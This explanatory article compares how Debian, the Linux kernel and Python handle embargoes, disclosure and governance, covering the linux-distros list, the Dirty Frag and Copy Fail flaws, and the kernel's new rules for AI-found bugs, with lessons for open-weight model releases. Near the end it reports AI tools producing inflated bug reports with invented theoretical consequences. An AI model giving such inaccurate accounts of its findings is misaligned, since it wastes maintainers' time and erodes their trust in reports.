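# How Debian, the Linux kernel and Python handle security-critical decisions, and what open model releases can borrow

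## Who makes decisions in a community-run software project, and what a model release consists of

Software is open source if anyone may read, change and redistribute its source code, the text that programmers write. Volunteers and company employees write much of this software together, in projects that no single company controls. Three of the best-known projects are Debian, an operating system that volunteers assemble from thousands of separate programs; the Linux kernel, the core program that runs the hardware in Debian systems, Android phones and most web servers; and Python, a programming language widely used in science and AI. Contributors do most of their work in public, which doesn't suit some of their security decisions. They have to keep certain vulnerabilities secret while someone prepares a fix, choose who may change the code, and respond when a trusted person or package turns out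 to be malicious.

Developers of open-weight AI models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, face related problems and have had far less time to develop practices for handling them. They first have to decide whether to publish a model at all. Once it is published, an attacker may tamper with it, or researchers may find a safety flaw when many people already have copies. How much the older projects' practices can help depends on practical details, starting with how code gets from the person who writes it to the person who runs it.

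### From contributor to user

A change to the Linux kernel starts as a patch, a text file that lists the lines to remove and add. According to the kernel's *How the development process works*, a guide for newcomers, the author first emails the patch to a public mailing list, where other developers criticise it. If it passes this review, it goes to a maintainer, a person with authority to accept changes into a project or a part of it. The kernel has separate maintainers for networking, memory management and so on. A maintainer who accepts the patch adds it to their own copy of the kernel, and other developers test the maintainers' combined copies in a tree called linux-next. Every two or three months Linus Torvalds, who began Linux in 1991, opens a two-week "merge window", and the senior maintainers ask him to merge the patches they have collected. For the next six to ten weeks he accepts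 little except fixes, and then he releases the new version.

Anyone along this route can stop a patch by refusing it or, often, by not answering. But a patch gets less scrutiny at each higher level. A typical release contains about 13,000 changes, far more than one person could read. Of the more than 9,500 patches in version 2.6.38, from 2011, Torvalds chose only 112 himself. For the rest he relied on the maintainers below him, who relied on others below them. Kernel developers call this the "chain of trust", and it rarely has more than two or three links. The first maintainer to accept a patch is probably the one who examines it most closely, so a bad patch that gets past that person is less likely to be caught later.

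Many projects then publish a release archive, a bundle of source files (often called a "tarball") for others to build from. Whoever prepares the archive can include files that are not in the public repository, and reviewers who read only the repository will not see them. The person who planted a backdoor in the compression tool xz in 2024 exploited this.

Most people get software from a distribution rather than from archives. A distribution is an operating system, such as Debian or Fedora, whose makers assemble it from many projects. To a Debian packager, xz and the kernel are "upstream"; Debian is "downstream" of both, and Ubuntu, whose makers start from Debian's packages, is further downstream. The Debian developer in charge of a package decides when to take a new upstream version, and can alter it or leave it out. In Debian's stable release, the one for everyday use, packagers mostly decline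 new versions. When upstream developers fix a flaw, the packagers apply the smallest change that repairs it to the old version, which they call backporting. In a 2025 talk reported in *Understanding Debian's security processes* (Brockmeier, 2025), the Debian developer Samuel Henrique explained that a whole new version might break something users depend on. Users have the last chance to stop a change, by never installing the update, but Henrique worried more about machines that had not been updated for a long time than about undiscovered flaws.

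### Who has the last word

The kernel's developers don't vote on code. According to the newcomers' guide, only Torvalds can merge changes into the official version, but others did so for one release in 2018. Williams and Corbet (2026), in *Documentation*, drafted a procedure for replacing him, which applies if those who run the official repository become "unwilling or unable" to continue. Within 72 hours, the organiser of the last Maintainers Summit, an invitation-only meeting, opens a discussion among the invitees, and within two weeks the group tells everyone else what will happen next. The draft contains no way to remove Torvalds against his will. Developers who lost faith in him could only leave with a copy of the code, which the kernel's licence allows.

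Debian's developers have had a written constitution since 1998 and ratified the current version in March 2022 (Debian, 2022). Under it, whoever does a piece of work normally decides how to do it. The Technical Committee, a panel of up to eight developers, can overrule that person only by a three-to-one majority. The developers as a whole can reverse almost anyone's decision through a vote called a general resolution. They need a simple majority to overrule the elected project leader, two to one to overrule the Technical Committee, and three to one to change the constitution.

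A proposal for such a vote needs K sponsors, where K is five or half the square root of the membership, whichever is smaller. Giraud (2026), in *Debian Project Leader election 2026 is over, Sruthi Chandran elected!*, counted 1,039 developers in April 2026, so half the square root is about 16 and K is five. Ten sponsors (2K) can immediately put a decision of the leader on hold until a quick vote settles whether the hold should last. The quorum is three times half the square root, or about 48 voters. In the April election, 347 developers voted, a third of the membership, and Sruthi Chandran was elected for a one-year term. The leader may take any decision that needs urgent action, but has no direct say over membership. Delegates admit and expel developers; the leader appoints the delegates but cannot reverse their decisions. The constitution's stated reason is to avoid a concentration of power.

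Python's creator, Guido van Rossum, led the project as "Benevolent Dictator for Life" until he stepped down in July 2018. The core team, the trusted volunteers who manage the project and its infrastructure, then compared several models of government and chose an elected Steering Council of five. The council's rules are set out in *PEP 13* (2018), a Python Enhancement Proposal, which is the project's format for formal decisions. The core team elects a new council after each feature release. The council decides by majority and should use its powers as little as possible. It cannot change its own rules, which takes two thirds of the votes in the core team, and it needs at least four votes out of five to expel a core team member. At most two council members may work for the same employer. Durbin (2025) reports that 74 of 106 eligible voters cast ballots in the December 2025 election.

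The projects differ most in what developers can do when their leaders make bad decisions. Python's core team can dismiss a council member, or the whole council, in a two-week vote with a two-thirds majority. Debian's developers can recall their leader. Kernel developers have no comparable vote, but they can leave. A company that releases an open-weight model is closer to the kernel's arrangement, but without the outside maintainers. Its staff decide everything about the official version, and the people who build on the model cannot vote or refuse a change on behalf of others.

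### One vulnerability, from report to update

OpenSSL is a library that many programs use to encrypt their connections. On 11 September 2025, Stanislav Fort of the security firm Aisle Research reported a flaw in its code for reading PKCS#12 files, which store certificates together with their private keys. He first told only the people who could fix the flaw, and both sides kept it secret until an agreed date. Security researchers call this coordinated disclosure, and the period of secrecy an embargo. Tomas Mraz, an OpenSSL developer, wrote the fix.

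On 13 January 2026, OpenSSL's developers warned the Linux distributions on a private mailing list that an advisory was coming, according to a log published by the list's host, Openwall (2026). On 27 January, OpenSSL (2026) released the advisory and the fixed versions together. The flaw now had a public number, CVE-2025-11187, in the catalogue that the American non-profit MITRE has run since 1999 so that everyone can refer to the same flaw. AlmaLinux, a free distribution that tracks Red Hat's commercial one, issued its update on 28 January, according to the vulnerability database GCVE (2026).

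The last two weeks of silence are easy to defend. Without the advance warning, distributions would still have been building and testing their updates when attackers got a description of the flaw. The four months before that are harder to defend, because on 14 October a second researcher, Hamza of the firm Metadust, independently reported the same flaw. OpenSSL's developers then knew that other people could find it, but users stayed exposed for another 105 days. An embargo protects people only while no attacker has made the same discovery, and those keeping the secret can't tell whether one has. The developers had rated the flaw moderate, which may explain the pace. They took 44 days to handle CVE-2025-15467, a more serious memory error that Fort reported on 14 December.

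Secrecy also limits the number of people who check the work. Two weeks after publication, Jan Lübbe, of the engineering company Pengutronix, pointed out that the more serious flaw affected another type of message, and OpenSSL (2026) had to correct its advisory. The Linux kernel's developers handle most bugs in the open for much the same reason. Their *Security bugs* document warns that a small closed group is less likely to find the best fix, because it may overlook legitimate uses of the code and can test less. Debian goes further and encourages reporters to publish even before a fix exists, unless that would clearly endanger users.

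A fix can also be published before the full explanation of the flaw. This happened in May 2026 with CVE-2026-46333, a flaw in the kernel's check on which programs may inspect others. The security firm Qualys (2026) reported it on 11 May, and Torvalds published the patch on 14 May. Qualys withheld its full analysis, which included working attacks, until 20 May, by which time most distributions had updated. A skilled attacker can sometimes work out the flaw from the patch, so the delay gave distributions only partial protection for a few days.

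Publishing a fix does not by itself protect users. The developers of curl, a tool for transferring data, told the distributions about CVE-2026-13608 on 28 August 2026 and published it on 2 September. Debian's *CVE-2026-13608*, a page in its public tracker, lists the flaw as fixed in the development branch but still open in the stable release, a deliberate choice marked with the note "Minor issue". Brockmeier explains that Debian's security team sends out urgent advisories for severe flaws, lets lesser ones wait up to two months for the next scheduled update, and leaves some unfixed when the repair is riskier than the flaw. Of the 40,274 CVEs that appeared in 2024, many of them irrelevant to Debian, its developers fixed 2,046 and issued 255 advisories for the stable release.

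### What a model release contains

The developers of an open-weight model usually put a folder of files on a model hub, a site such as Hugging Face that hosts and distributes models. The contents vary, but most releases include these parts.

| Part | What it does | Can a person check it by reading? |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Billions of numbers, which training adjusted; they hold nearly everything the model has learned | No |
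| Configuration | A short text file with the model's dimensions, such as its number of layers | Yes |
| Tokenizer | The vocabulary and rules for cutting text into the numbered pieces that the model works on | Largely, though it is long |
| Chat template | A short script that puts a conversation into the layout the model saw in training, sometimes with standing instructions | Yes, though few users look |
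| Loading code | Programs, usually in Python, that assemble the model; often part of a shared library, sometimes in the folder itself | Yes |
| Licence | The legal terms for using, changing and passing on the model | Yes |

Open model releases usually include neither the training data nor a practical way to repeat the training run. One exception is the Allen Institute for AI, which publishes the data and training code for its OLMo models. Even then, repeating the run would take a great deal of computing and would be unlikely to produce the same weights, because small differences in the order of calculation across many chips add up over a long run. A Debian packager can build a program from source code and compare the result with someone else's build, but nobody can do that for the weights of a large model. Someone who downloads the weights can run and modify the model, but what they have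 is closer to a compiled program than to source code.

Nobody can review a model's weights the way a maintainer reviews a patch. The maintainer sees which lines changed and can ask the author why. Even a little further training may slightly change most of a model's billions of weights, and a reader can learn almost nothing from a list of the changes about how the model will behave differently. Researchers can work out what some of the weights represent, but not enough to certify a whole model. Reviewers therefore have to run the model and observe it, and they will miss any behaviour that appears only in response to something they did not think to try.

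Publishers also cannot recall copies that people have downloaded. The same is true of OpenSSL, but a Debian machine can check for updates, and its owner normally wants them because a vulnerability in OpenSSL endangers the owner first. A downloaded model is a folder of files that works the same way until someone replaces it. The person running the model may also benefit from a safety flaw. For example, someone who wants help with a weapon has no reason to install a version that refuses.

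People train a released model further on their own data, merge it with another or compress it to fit on a laptop, and then publish the result under a new name. These derivative models can inherit the original's flaws, and later repairs to the original do not reach them. Software has a milder form of this problem because programs often contain copies of other projects' code. Debian's contributors keep track of those copies, as a reader noted in the comments under Brockmeier's article, and can usually apply much the same patch to each one. But the maker of a derivative model generally has to start again from the corrected checkpoint (a new saved version of the weights) and redo the extra training, provided they have heard about the problem and still have the data.

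## The private mailing list where Linux distributions share unreleased fixes

OpenSSL's developers gave two weeks' warning on a private list called linux-distros. Alexander Peslyak, a security specialist better known as Solar Designer, has run it since 2011 through his project Openwall. A sister list, distros, also reaches the makers of non-Linux systems such as FreeBSD. Both lists have the same rules, and Openwall's published figures combine them. When an embargo ends, the person who reported the flaw announces it on a third list, oss-security, which anyone can read.

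### Who may join

The rules are on a public page, Openwall's *Operating system distribution security contact lists*, with nine conditions for membership. A distribution must:

1. be an actively maintained Unix-like system with substantial open-source components;
2. have users outside its own organisation;
3. have a public record, at least a year long, of releasing security fixes within 10 days of a flaw's publication, and preferably much faster;
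4. do more than rebuild another distribution, or else show convincingly that early notice would let it release fixes sooner;
5. take part in public security communities, at the very least by following oss-security;
6. accept the list's policy;
7. contribute work to the list, preferably in an area it names in advance;
8. be able to handle encrypted email;
9. have someone vouch for at least one of its people, either a current member or an unaffiliated person who has been active on oss-security for years.

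Applicants argue for membership on oss-security, where anyone can object. Openwall subscribes only individuals, each with their own encryption key, and refuses shared addresses that forward mail to a team.

Most of these conditions follow from one trade-off. Every extra subscriber makes it more likely that an unfixed flaw will leak, and the risk is worth taking only if that subscriber can turn the warning into an update within days. A distribution that needs two months to release a fix gains little from hearing about the flaw a week early. The same is true of one that rebuilds someone else's packages, since it has to wait for those packages anyway. The list therefore depends on having few recipients who can each ship fixes quickly, which leaves people who run other distributions without advance warning.

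### From the first email to publication

Someone who finds a flaw should normally report it first to the developers of the affected software, so that a fix is ready and the developers have agreed to the list's deadline. Reporters of Linux kernel flaws must notify the kernel's security team and wait for a fix before writing to linux-distros. Openwall wants reports only of medium- or high-severity flaws, and only if distributions can do something useful before publication. It prefers that minor flaws go straight to oss-security.

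The reporter then emails one of the two private lists, preferably encrypted, with the tag "[vs]" in the subject line. The server rejects most messages without the tag, which keeps out spam and shows that the sender has probably read the rules. In the same message the reporter proposes a publication date at most 14 days away, though Openwall prefers less than 7. One day is a reasonable minimum, but a few hours' notice may help in an extreme case. A reporter who hears nothing within 48 hours should write again.

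Members may share what they learn only with colleagues who need it to prepare the fix or, in rare extreme cases, to protect the distribution's own essential servers. Those colleagues must first accept the same terms. Members can't tell customers or the rest of their company. They also can't ship the fix early without explanation, because the changes could give clues about the flaw to anyone who looks at them.

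A member who leaks something must immediately tell the reporter and the list, including the extent of the leak if they know it. They must then investigate and report exactly how far the information spread and what they are doing to prevent another leak.

When the date arrives, the reporter has to post to oss-security with enough detail for non-members to fix the flaw too. Everyone outside the list depends on this post, which often comes from someone they don't know. If the reporter also gave the list an exploit (working attack code), they may delay publishing it or withhold it. Openwall encourages them to publish it 1 to 30 days later, depending on how long they think others would need to write their own.

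### How long the secrets last

The two lists received 139 reports between January and October 2026, according to Openwall. The median embargo lasted 6.73 days and the mean 8.62. The shortest lasted under two hours and concerned a release of the file-copying tool rsync that fixed regressions. The longest lasted 57.65 days.

Twenty of the 139 embargoes went past the 14-day limit. Eleven ran over by less than a day, including all five from OpenSSL, whose developers routinely take the full two weeks and publish minutes or hours late. The other nine clearly broke the rule.

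| Software | Reported | Planned date | Posted to oss-security | Days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| shim and GRUB2 (start-up programs) | 21 June | 1 July | 18 August | 57.65 |
| Linux kernel, KTLS with sockmap | 18 March | 31 March | 7 May | 49.69 |
| Kata Containers | 11 July | 20 July | 23 August | 43.40 |
| BusyBox | 13 July | 27 July | 24 August | 42.07 |
| sed | 11 April | 20 April | 13 May | 31.98 |
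| gzip | 25 July | 1 August | 23 August | 28.90 |
| Kata Containers | 16 April | 22 April | 13 May | 26.49 |
| Linux kernel, KVM | 10 March | 29 March | 30 March | 20.17 |
| Linux kernel, net/tls | 16 May | 30 May | 2 June | 17.14 |

Only the KVM embargo, on a flaw in the kernel's virtualisation code, was planned to run past the limit. In the other eight cases, the planned date was within the limit but passed without a post to oss-security. This did little harm for sed and the April flaw in Kata Containers, because a notice had appeared elsewhere on 22 April. Those two flaws were actually secret for 11 and 6 days respectively. The BusyBox reporter had announced that they were withdrawing the report.

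The person who submitted the shim and GRUB2 report was working with an AI assistant and first asked for a 90-day embargo. Solar Designer (2026) explained in *AI slop "Combined chain advisory — fallback.efi/SBAT/memdisk bypass"* that the discussion suggested the report had no security relevance, but that the reporter still should have published it on 1 July. Solar Designer eventually posted it himself. The year's longest embargo therefore probably put nobody at risk.

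The second longest is more worrying, because nobody used the seven weeks of secrecy. It began badly, as Solar Designer (2026) recounted in *Linux kernel*. The reporter had apparently followed outdated instructions for syzkaller, a tool that searches for kernel bugs automatically, and written to linux-distros and the kernel's security team at about the same time. After that, in words James (2026) quoted, "literally everyone dropped the ball", including two distributions that had volunteered to help with such things. The reporter, xw x (2026), apologised on 11 May and added that the kernel team had not yet come back with a specific fix.

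The overdue sed and Kata posts of 13 May went out 17 minutes apart, and three more went out within 13 hours on 23 and 24 August. This timing suggests that somebody was clearing a backlog. If so, nobody acted on the missed dates until someone went through the old reports.

Excluding the nine long cases lowers the 2026 mean from 8.62 to about 6.8 days, very near the median. The pages for 2024 and 2025 show that the typical embargo has barely changed over three years, while the number of reports has grown greatly.

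| Year | Reports | Median days | Mean days | Longest | More than a day over the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 57 | 7.41 | 6.95 | 14.75 | 0 |
| 2025 | 79 | 6.99 | 6.95 | 20.16 | 2 |
| 2026, January to October | 139 | 6.73 | 8.62 | 57.65 | 9 |

These counts understate the growth in work because one report can cover many flaws. In March 2026 the curl developers sent a separate message for each of four flaws, but in October they announced 24 flaws in a single message. An rsync report in August covered 33 flaws.

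Lapses have grown faster than reports, from 2 in 79 to 9 in 139, though that is still only about one in fifteen. Gentoo and later Amazon used to compile the statistics as their contribution to the list, until the job fell vacant. Openwall labels its figures for 2021 and 2022 "incomplete, unreliable". When Solar Designer reconstructed the 2023 figures, he found similar lapses, with several reports far past the limit (*announcing sponsorship; distros list statistics for 2023*, 2024). One kernel report had waited 307 days, although a related patch had appeared in public after 15.

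Openwall then took over the job, with money from the Open Source Security Foundation, a Linux Foundation project. Solar Designer aimed to count reports as they came in and catch missed dates promptly. This seems to have worked in 2024, but it no longer worked reliably in 2026, when there were more than twice as many reports.

Embargoes can also fail by ending early, but the averages don't show this because shorter embargoes make them look better. Dirty Frag, a kernel flaw reported in May 2026, was meant to stay private for five days but became public after four hours. The embargo on a compromise at eMudhra, a company that issues the certificates websites use to prove their identity, was planned for two weeks and lasted less than a day. The reporter of a flaw in uutils coreutils, a set of basic command-line tools, planned a one-week embargo and then learned that the flaw was already public.

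### Whether a public fix ends an embargo

Openwall generally treats a flaw as public once its fix is in a repository that anyone can read. This works for most projects because they publish the fix and the announcement together. Kernel developers instead send a security fix through the same public mailing lists and repositories as any other patch, leave out any sign that it concerns security, and expect its connection to security to stay unclear for a while.

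In February 2022 the two customs collided. A reporter who had already sent a kernel flaw to linux-distros planned to ignore its policy, and a member from a major distribution tried to enforce it. A kernel maintainer then said that he had directed the reporter to the list himself, despite the reporter's explicit objections to the rules, because he expected members to be "reasonable" and not apply them. In May, Solar Designer (2022), in *linux-distros list policy and Linux kernel*, put the question to oss-security with five options:

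- leave things as they were;
- make an exception for the kernel;
- enforce the rule strictly and handle fewer kernel flaws;
- ask people not to send kernel flaws at all;
- close the list.

He liked none of them. He worried that with an exception, distributions would probably also have to hold back their updates until the embargo ended, while some attackers worked out the flaw from the public patch.

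Greg Kroah-Hartman (2022), who maintains the stable kernel releases, wanted the exception because a patch gets more review and testing in public, the reason also given in the kernel's documentation. If list members respond to a public patch by announcing the flaw at once, users learn that they are vulnerable before they can get the update. He proposed that a public patch should leave an embargo intact unless the patch or the discussion around it reveals the security problem, and he saw no reason to limit this to the kernel.

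Jason Donenfeld, himself a member of the kernel's security team, disagreed. People read commit logs, the public record of changes, to find disguised security fixes, and Donenfeld (2022) had once done so nearly every day. He wrote that they trade or exploit some of what they find. He argued that anyone skilled enough to write a kernel exploit can also read the log, so a flaw is public once its fix is, and the list should forward it to oss-security automatically. He thought delaying the announcement helped a company's public relations more than its users' security.

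Kroah-Hartman conceded that attackers read commits, but replied that there are different "grades" of attacker and that many only run ready-made attacks from toolkits such as Metasploit. A short delay before the announcement, he argued, lets some users install the fix before the toolkit includes the attack. They therefore disagreed about how many attackers can recognise a silent fix, and how much harm those attackers do in the days before the announcement compared with attackers who rely on it. Neither offered figures.

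Vegard Nossum, who works on Oracle's Linux distribution, preferred a third arrangement, in which developers and distributions release the patch and the finished updates at the same moment. This gives people who read commits the smallest possible head start, but it requires keeping the patch off the public lists until then, which the kernel developers didn't want. Nossum (2022) supported Kroah-Hartman's proposal as a second choice.

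Anyone who reports a flaw to linux-distros accepts a duty to publish it within 14 days, and this duty probably matters more than the head start. Thadeu Cascardo (2022), of Ubuntu's maker Canonical, noted that people who report only to the kernel's security team accept no such duty and might never disclose the flaw. Kroah-Hartman confirmed this. Donenfeld thought the main value of linux-distros was that it prevented flaws from staying undisclosed. That counts against his own conclusion, because strict enforcement would have sent more kernel reports to the team that has no deadline.

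Solar Designer counted roughly 4.5 votes for relaxing the rule and one against, though he did not want to decide by majority alone. On 24 May 2022 he wrote the exception into the policy. It covers only kernel flaws that the kernel's security team is handling or has very recently handled. Other developers who want the same treatment need "very sound reasoning" and must be ready to publish at once if their argument is rejected.

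By August 2023 the curl developers had won an exception too, partly because of the same difficulty with testing in private. The exception now covers flaws they rate low or medium. They published the fix for CVE-2025-0665 on 12 December 2024, told the distributions on 28 January 2025 and announced the flaw on 5 February. For almost eight weeks, an attentive reader of curl's repository could have found a flaw that most users had not heard of.

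### StackRot and the 2023 compromise

The exception left two other differences unresolved, and both came up in July 2023 over StackRot, a flaw in the kernel's memory management. Kernel developers normally allow an embargo of up to 7 days from when a fix is ready, while linux-distros members count 14 days from the first message, whether or not a fix exists. The list also required anyone who shared an exploit to publish it within 7 days of announcing the flaw. According to Solar Designer (2023), in *linux-distros list policy and Linux kernel, again*, Linus Torvalds objected that the decision to publish an exploit belonged to the reporter alone.

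The rules caused no serious trouble for StackRot, but arguing about them exhausted the kernel's security team. The team changed the Linux kernel's *Security bugs* document to tell reporters "NEVER" to contact linux-distros before discussing a flaw with the team. Solar Designer found the note attached to the change "spiteful" but approved of the change, because many reporters had been writing to the list without reading its policy. Seth Arnold of Canonical was also tired of the subject. Arnold (2023) wrote that he kept getting messages about rules and deadlines, and that emails about the policy usually outnumbered those about the flaw.

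Solar Designer wanted exploits published because an exploit that stays in members' mailboxes makes them attractive targets, and if someone steals it unnoticed, only attackers benefit. Others can also use a published exploit, for instance to test their own version of a fix. Donald Buczek, who runs the computers of a research institute, can't restart them with a new kernel every few days. He wrote that an exploit is sometimes his quickest way to find out whether a machine is vulnerable and whether a workaround protects it.

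On 8 September 2023 Solar Designer made publishing exploits optional. He explained that nobody can reasonably force someone to publish one when an employer, a vendor or a government official is threatening them.

Solar Designer kept the 14-day limit, which had serious critics. Tarreau (2023), of the kernel's security team, described a flaw in how the kernel generates random values that took perhaps three months of work with the reporter. Johannes Segitz of SUSE, a former subscriber, called the limit the list's major problem and said, in a comment that Solar Designer reproduced, that people avoided it by sharing details among themselves first and notifying the list late. But counting from the fix, as the kernel developers do, would permit an embargo of any length. Solar Designer feared that reporters would then bring the list processor flaws, which manufacturers may keep secret for 3 to 12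 months or longer. Nobody could expect several dozen mailboxes to stay secure for that long.

In October 2023, the kernel developers solved the problem from their side with Tarreau's patch to the kernel's documentation. It replaced the "NEVER" paragraph with an explanation of the two clocks, and advised reporters to contact linux-distros only once the maintainers had accepted a fix. Two weeks are then usually enough, because distributions only need to build, test and release. The drawback is that distributions hear later and have less chance to improve the fix. Segitz had described this order of events as a way around the list, and it became the recommended procedure for kernel flaws.

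## Dirty Frag and the Linux kernel's new rules for reporting security bugs

The kernel's developers want distributions to hear about a flaw only once a fix exists. Under this approach, distributions had about four hours in May 2026 to prepare for Dirty Frag, a pair of flaws that let an ordinary user of a Linux machine take full control of it. Five days later, the developers accepted a new rule that reporters should treat every bug found with AI as already public.

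### The security team and its seven days

Someone who finds a serious kernel flaw normally writes to the maintainers of the affected code and copies in the kernel's security team. The team, a private mailing list of developers, checks the report, works out who else should see it and helps with the fix. It can't sign non-disclosure agreements because it isn't a formal body, and a separate group assigns CVE numbers.

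Linux kernel developers prefer to publish a fix as soon as it works. Under the kernel's *Security bugs* document, the reporter or an affected company can ask them to wait up to seven days, or up to fourteen in exceptional cases if the flaw is critical enough. The only acceptable reason for waiting is to allow time to test the fix and roll it out widely. If the flaw is already public, they release the fix at once.

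The security team then makes no announcement. It keeps the report, any exploit and the reporter's name permanently confidential unless the reporter agrees to publish them. A distribution's developers therefore see one more patch among thousands, with no sign that it is urgent.

### Copy Fail

That silence caused harm in April 2026. The security firm Theori had used its AI tool, Xint Code, to scan the kernel's cryptography code, and in about an hour it found a flaw that had been there since 2017. The flaw, which Theori named Copy Fail, let an ordinary user become root, the administrator account that controls everything on the machine.

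Theori reported the flaw to the security team on 23 March. Developers merged a fix on 1 April, and Theori published the flaw with a short working exploit on 29 April. The major distributions began shipping the fix only in the days after that, according to InfoQ's *Copy Fail and Dirty Frag*. So for four weeks anyone could read the fix while most machines were still vulnerable.

The vulnerability analyst Will Dormann, posting as wdormann, asked whether things would have gone better if Theori had also told the linux-distros list before publishing. Its members could have learned why this flaw deserved more attention than "the rest of the sea of Linux kernel CVEs". It could be exploited reliably on nearly every distribution, and a public exploit was coming. The existing rules allowed Theori to tell the list. The fix was ready on 1 April, and a report in mid-April would have met the list's 14-day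 limit.

### Dirty Frag, by date

Theori's work prompted Hyunwoo Kim, an independent researcher, to look for similar flaws, and he found two. One was in the kernel's support for IPsec, which encrypts network traffic, and the other was in its support for RxRPC, a protocol used mainly by the AFS file-sharing system. Each was exploitable on some distributions where the other wasn't, and together they gave Kim root access on every major distribution he tried.

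Kim reported both flaws privately to the kernel's developers on 29 and 30 April, according to Help Net Security's *Dirty Frag*. In his own timeline, Kim also says that on the 29th he sent a working exploit for the RxRPC flaw and posted a patch for it to netdev, the public mailing list for networking code. Posting there was the normal route for a kernel fix.

On 5 May the fix for the IPsec flaw, by the maintainer Steffen Klassert, went into the networking developers' public repository.

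On 7 May Kim told the linux-distros mailing list about Dirty Frag. The members agreed to keep the details private until 12 May, on the condition that Kim would publish early if an outsider released an exploit first. That same day, someone using the name SiCk posted a working exploit for the IPsec flaw on GitHub. Kim consulted the distributions and, at their request, published everything about four hours after his message to the list, by Openwall's count.

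The RxRPC flaw still had no finished fix. AlmaLinux's developers had test kernels ready that day and production updates on 8 May, faster than most. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Rushed Patches Follow Broken Embargo on New Linux Kernel Vulnerabilities*, Microsoft's security researchers said, also on 8 May, that they had seen limited activity that looked like attacks using either Dirty Frag or Copy Fail.

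As that headline suggests, many people assumed that someone on the list had leaked. SiCk denied it the same evening on oss-security. In *Copy Fail 2 / Dirty Frag*, SiCk (2026) wrote that they had had no contact with anyone on the private list and had not known about the 12 May date. They said they had written the exploit from Klassert's public commit, which they read after Brad Spengler, a kernel security specialist, publicly remarked that it resembled Copy Fail. SiCk also apologised to Kim. They told iTnews, for *Parallel bug discovery triggers premature Linux LPE disclosure*, that "Anyone can read code commits" and that they had used no AI to find the flaw.

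Sam James of the Gentoo distribution accepted this account and thought it important to correct the record, because the episode showed how quickly people now turn fixes into exploits (James, 2026). SiCk could vouch only for their own exploit, but the account is plausible because everything they described using was public.

Donenfeld had warned of this in his 2022 dispute with Kroah-Hartman, who thought a few quiet days after a fix would help. Here one reader needed at most two days to recognise the fix and write an attack. SiCk published it, which at least warned everyone. Someone who kept it secret could have used it until 12 May against machines whose distributions were still building updates. But this is only one case, and an unusually easy one, because Copy Fail had shown everyone what to look for a week earlier.

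The kernel's rules allowed Kim to tell linux-distros about the flaw after the fix was accepted and before it was merged, but he wrote two days after the merge. By then, anyone who followed the networking repository had a head start on the distributions.

### Fragnesia

On 13 May a group called V12 Security published an exploit for another flaw in the same family, Fragnesia. According to Kim, the flaw had been harmless until the 5 May fix for Dirty Frag accidentally made it reachable, so the exposure lasted about nine days. If he was right, people who had installed that fix promptly were exposed to Fragnesia, and people who hadn't were still exposed to Dirty Frag. V12 instead claimed that Fragnesia affected every version that Dirty Frag did. Schaumann (2026) asked on oss-security which account was correct.

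Jan Schaumann also asked whether V12 had really published the code without notifying the kernel's developers or the distributions. He accepted that embargoes were quickly losing their usefulness, but objected to a "drop it while it's hot" approach that seemed designed to promote an AI bug-finding service.

Fragnesia is also weak evidence against the kernel developers' main argument for working in the open, that more reviewers produce better fixes. Patches for Dirty Frag had been on a public list since the end of April, and nobody there stopped the faulty one. A small private group might well have missed the problem too. In October, researchers found another path that the Dirty Frag fix did not cover.

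### Bugs found with AI count as public

On 9 May, two days after Dirty Frag came out, Willy Tarreau posted the third version of a set of changes to the rules for reporting security bugs. Tarreau (2026) had added a requirement that anyone who used AI to find a bug "must treat it as public". The reason given was that, in the security team's experience, such bugs "systematically surface simultaneously across multiple researchers, often on the same day". In his covering note, Tarreau credited the change to Linus Torvalds and Kroah-Hartman. Jonathan Corbet, who maintains the kernel's documentation, accepted the set on 12 May, and it went into Linux 7.1.

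Reporters still had to hold back the reproducer (the code or steps that trigger the bug) because others could use it to cause harm. Maintainers could ask for it privately.

The same changes narrowed what the security team would handle to urgent, easily exploited flaws that threaten many users on correctly configured machines. A new document describes the kernel's threat model, the list of attacks the kernel is meant to withstand. Its exclusions include attacks that need physical access to the machine, flaws found only in outdated kernels, and attacks that need billions of attempts and that ordinary monitoring would detect first. Most reports to the team had described ordinary bugs that their finders mistook for security problems.

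Many of those reports came from AI tools. Tarreau complained that they were too long, full of formatting and contained invented theoretical consequences, so overloaded maintainers sometimes had to ignore them. By the middle of the year, the rules also required AI assistants to check that the bug is real, write and build a fix, and prepare a plain-text report that starts with a list of the people who should receive it.

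After six months of small edits the document had become inconsistent, so Tarreau tidied it with 14 patches, which Torvalds merged in November for the fifth test version of Linux 7.4. Most of the work was rearrangement, but the rule about AI became a full procedure. A reporter sends the fix and a description through the normal public review, leaving out how anyone might exploit the bug. The reporter then sends the report and the reproducer privately to the maintainers, with a pointer to the public patch. *Linux kernel rewrites its security bug reporting rules* (Pogorelec, 2026) quotes the justification that "Keeping it private would protect nobody". Reporters who follow the procedure "will never be blamed for it".

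| Kind of bug | Fix | Reproducer |
|---|---|---|
| Urgent and easy to exploit, found without AI | May stay private, usually for 7 days at most | Private |
| Found with AI | Public from the start | Private, to the maintainers |
| Outside the threat model | Public | Private if it could endanger users |
| In a file with one maintainer and no changes for over a year | Public; no private report needed | Private if it could endanger users |

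The developers also had a practical reason to want fixes in public. Several groups of maintainers automatically test every patch posted to their lists, and an automated reviewer called Sashiko examines the patches too. Rudra (2026), in *Ignore Linux Kernel Maintainers for 7 Days, Face Consequences*, points out that a fix sent privately misses these checks and then ends up on the lists anyway. First-time reporters must now send only one report and wait until someone confirms that it is in good shape. The maintainers will probably drop a report if its author doesn't answer their questions within seven days.

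Whether a flaw counts as public now depends on how the reporter found it. This test is awkward because if AI tools can find a bug within a day, they can find it just as quickly when a person first noticed it by reading the code. The developers also have to take the reporter's word about the method, and a reporter who wants an embargo has a reason not to mention using AI.

### How many flaws there are to handle

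Kroah-Hartman showed the increase on a slide for a conference in Paris in September 2026. From Linux 6.9 to 6.19, developers fixed around 500 CVEs per release, according to TechSpot (2026). Linux Magazine's *2,000 Vulnerabilities per Linux Release* reported that the figure jumped to about 1,200 for Linux 7.0 and nearly 2,000 for 7.2. Many of these flaws are years old, and people are only now finding them.

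The CVE counts exaggerate the danger. The kernel's CVE team gives a number to any bug fix that might conceivably matter for security, according to the policy a reader quoted in a FreeBSD forum thread, *The Linux Kernel Is Approaching 2,000 CVEs Per Release*. The news site Phoronix, as quoted in Slashdot's item of the same title, judged that most of the new CVEs were minor and often in old or obscure drivers. But someone still has to read each report to find out whether it is minor. InfoQ reported that even in the spring, maintainers told the Anthropic researcher Nicholas Carlini that security lists were getting five to ten valid reports a day.

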